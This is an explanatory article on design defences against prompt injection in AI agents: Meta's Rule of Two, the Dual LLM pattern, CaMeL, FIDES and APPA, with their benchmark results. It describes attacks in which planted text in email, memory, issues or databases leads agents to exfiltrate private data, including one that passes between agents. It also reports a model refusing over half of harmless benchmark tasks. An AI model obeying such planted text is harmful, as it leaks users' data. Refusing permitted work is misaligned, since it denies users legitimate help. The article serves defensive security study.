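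### Meta's Rule of Two

The simplest such design is a limit on what one agent may do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to let an agent work unsupervised only if it has at most two of three properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, a person or another reliable check has to approve the assistant's actions. A new session starts with an empty context window, so an assistant can have a different two of these three properties in each session. This works only if nothing harmful carries over from earlier sessions. In the ZombieAgent attack, planted rules reached new conversations through ChatGPT's memory.

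Property A is the same as untrusted input, but B and C are broader than their counterparts in the three-part combination. B includes systems an attacker could damage as well as data worth stealing, and C includes any change the agent can make as well as exits. The rule therefore covers some harm that involves no leak. For example, an assistant has all three properties if a stranger's email can trick it into adding false appointments to a calendar.

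Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads strangers' messages, can see the whole inbox and can send mail. A developer could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without sensitive data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Restricting what it sends probably suits a mail assistant best, but the developer has to find every way data can leave. EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through an image in an answer, even though Copilot already required approval for sending mail. A developer who had counted only the sending tools would have wrongly concluded that Copilot had only two of the three properties.

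Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that matter little to its user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta still changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on the developer's judgment about which systems are sensitive.

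An agent without access to sensitive systems or private data can still leak what its user types. Meta gives the example of a research assistant that browses the web, which reads untrusted text and can communicate externally. Meta suggests limiting the assistant's access to private information "beyond the initial prompt". If that prompt describes a medical symptom, a malicious page could still make the assistant send the description out.

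Meta also allows an agent to change properties within a session. For example, it could browse the web, have its ability to communicate permanently switched off, and then access internal systems. Planted text from the web would still be in the context window when the private data arrived, so every exit would have to stay closed, including images in the answer.

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, offered a similar choice when it launched in October 2025. In "logged out mode", its agent could use websites without access to the user's accounts. For sensitive sites where the user was logged in, OpenAI described a "watch mode" that paused the agent if the user looked away from the tab. When Willison tested this on GitHub and a bank's website, the agent kept working after he switched to another program. Meta also warns that users may confirm actions blindly, so supervision is a weak substitute for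 removing a property.

### One model plans and another reads

The Rule of Two takes an ability away from the whole assistant. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) instead proposed dividing the abilities between two models. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools, but it never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

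If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process works like this:

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
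4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

Planted instructions in the email can corrupt the summary, but they never reach the privileged model, which has the tools. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can check that answer, for example by confirming that it is one of a few fixed categories. Tptacek's later proposal for Supabase tickets used the same idea.

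The chat window can still leak data. If the quarantined model summarizes a day's mail, the attacker's message and the private ones share a context window, and the model could write an image address that contains a password. Willison therefore wanted to block outside images and limit links to approved sites. He still called his solution "pretty bad", because it was complicated to build and an attacker might persuade the user to copy private data into a website.

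### CaMeL tracks where each value came from

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) described another gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the correct steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the plan exactly and send the document to the attacker.

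CaMeL addresses this by turning the user's request into a program and running it in a special interpreter. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The planning model uses only the request to write a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and passes that address to the mail tool. As the interpreter runs the program, it tracks which values came from which others. Because the address came from an email, the interpreter applies a policy before sending. If the address is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

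CaMeL therefore has two protections. First, planted text cannot add steps, because the planning model writes the program before the system fetches the text. In the earlier hotel attack, a program for comparing hotels would have had no line to search the mailbox, and the hotel's page could not have added one. Second, the policies guard steps already in the program, such as sending mail to an address that an attacker may have supplied.

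The design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the planning model never sees the user's mail and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. But somebody has to write and update the policies. The system also asks users to confirm uncertain cases, which risks approval fatigue.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with attacks made by planting instructions. They wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design again on five models. Ilia Shumailov worked on both papers, so the new test is not fully independent.

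In an adapted version of AgentDojo, one agent received the user's request and assigned parts of it to specialized agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 trials for each model and setup.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
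| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also reduced the number of harmless tasks that the agents completed. On AssetOpsBench, a second benchmark of professional tasks for several agents, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the planning model has to write the code that handles a tool's results before seeing any. An ordinary agent can look at a result and adjust, but CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output format in advance, which the researchers had to add.

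The researchers got these figures by running CaMeL without its policies, which it would have needed to stop an attacker from replacing Bob's address. The policies would also have blocked or interrupted more tasks than these figures show.

For the strongest models, the benchmark also shows little benefit from CaMeL to offset its drawbacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks may be too weak. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks even when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. Neither result gives a good estimate of what would happen in an office.

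### Agents that are safe alone but leak together

The few attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited how one agent passes a task to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with three agents that each use CaMeL. One coordinates the work, one reads a database, and one sends notifications by email or Slack. The user asks the agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

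The database agent and the coordinator treat the planted text as untrusted, so their programs do not change. The coordinator then puts the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model adds a step that emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

Here the composition problem arises between agents instead of tools. The fix gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version. The fix reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

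### Labels for secrecy and trust

CaMeL fixes the steps before the assistant reads anything. Information-flow control lets the assistant plan as it goes, but labels everything the assistant reads and checks those labels before each important action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

Each piece of data has a label with two parts: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. If the model combines two pieces, the result gets the lower trust and only the readers who may see both. If *x* has readers *R*ₓ and *y* has readers *R*ᵧ, the readers of the combined text are

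*R*ₓ ∩ *R*ᵧ.

For example, if Ann and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary. The system cannot determine which parts of the context window influenced the model, so it treats all of them as influences.

Before a tool sends anything out, FIDES can apply two rules. Under the secrecy rule, everyone who can read the destination must also be allowed to read the data. Under the trust rule, the decision to call the tool must not depend on untrusted text.

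Invariant's attack on the GitHub MCP server shows how the labels work:

| Step | Label of the context window afterwards | Does FIDES allow the step? |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about open issues | Trusted, readable by everyone | Yes |
| The assistant fetches the planted public issue | Untrusted, readable by everyone | Yes |
| The assistant reads a private file | Untrusted, readable only by the owner | Yes |
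| The assistant tries to open a public pull request | No change | No |

FIDES refuses the last step under both rules. Everyone can read a public pull request, but only the owner may read the private file. The decision to open the pull request was also made with a stranger's text in the context window. A cautious designer could apply the trust rule to reading private files too, so that FIDES would refuse one step earlier.

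The secrecy rule would block the assistant from publishing a private file even if the user had asked it to and no outside text was involved. Costa and colleagues explain that a designer can apply only the trust rule in such cases, assuming that a release in a trusted context is intentional. But then nothing would stop a leak caused by the model's own mistake.

### A useful task that the trust rule blocks

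Now suppose the issue is an honest bug report, and the user asks the assistant to fix the bug and open a public pull request. The assistant reads no private files, so the secrecy rule allows the pull request. The trust rule still blocks it because a stranger wrote the report.

The experimental label checks in GitHub's Copilot CLI would allow this pull request because no private text is present. However, a stranger's issue can then influence what the assistant publishes.

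FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data. When a tool returns text that would lower the context window's trust level, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A separate model without tools can answer questions about the hidden text. A developer can limit the answer to yes or no, for example when the next step depends only on whether an email contains a meeting request. That answer carries at most one bit, too little to hold a planted instruction, so a policy can allow the planning model to act on it.

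Hiding untrusted text from the planning model helps less with the bug report, because the planning model would have to organize the work without reading the description of the bug. The separate model could still draft a fix, and the planning model could submit the draft without seeing it if the policy allowed untrusted text in a pull request.

Costa and colleagues tested these ideas on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. None succeeded once they turned the checks on, whether or not the agent could hide text. Hiding text is therefore mainly a way to win back useful work, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

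| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 16 percentage points fewer office tasks than the unprotected agent and about 46 points fewer banking and Slack tasks. The paper describes the loss as modest, which is hard to accept for this model. In many of the banking tasks, the user wants the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, and the trust rule can't distinguish this from an attack. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on what the agent finds in its data, compared with only 5% of the office tasks.

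A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. But no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

### Getting past a refusal safely

Labels only become stricter during a session, so one stranger's email can block every later task that sends something out. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to continue. The agent can read risky text in a temporary copy of the session, which returns only an answer in a fixed format, while the main session keeps its old label. A planted instruction can still make the copy return a wrong answer, but it cannot insert new text. A person or a fixed rule can also approve one exact action without relaxing the checks on later ones.

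The system also checks what a tool is going to read. A single tool call could read a confidential file and email it, so checking only the current context window would miss the private data.

In tests on two benchmarks, APPA kept task completion between 64.2% and 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Other groups need to repeat the tests, because the corresponding author has an address at the company Archestra and one of the two benchmarks seems to be the researchers' own.

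### What these designs leave open

Every check depends on correct labels, and the FIDES test had unusually good ones. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company does not know in advance where an attacker will plant text. A company may also mislabel who is allowed to read the data. FIDES listed only an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although somebody may have shared it more widely. A server that labels everything in a public repository as public would mislabel an unpublished security advisory stored there. If a company marks a document as trusted because a classifier found no planted instructions, the guarantee holds only if the classifier was right.

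Data can also leak through the agent's choice of action. If a user asks an agent to open one web page when a medical test is positive and another when it is negative, anyone who can see which page the agent opened learns the result, even though neither address contains it. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of leak open, because preventing it would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read private data. CaMeL has a similar gap, because untrusted text can affect which of the planned steps the interpreter runs, though it cannot add new ones. These leaks are usually small, but ZombieAgent showed that an agent can reveal a password through many small choices.

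Errors in the policies or the software are another risk. *CaMeLoT* (2026) argues that CaMeL cannot easily express rules about a whole task, such as a requirement that something eventually happens, because it checks one tool call at a time. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and proposes an interpreter with a formal proof of correctness, but that system also had to relax its defences for some kinds of tasks.

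None of these designs makes the text in the final answer reliable. Costa and colleagues do not treat answers to the user as consequential by default, so a developer has to add a check on answers to stop a leak like EchoLeak. Even if that check blocks images and outside links, the answer may still contain a false summary or a stranger's bank details. Some tasks require the user to act on such text. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a password-reset link from the mailbox, and FIDES failed to return the right one because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest returning only links from trusted addresses, which would work for a service the user already knows but not for one emailing the user for the first time.
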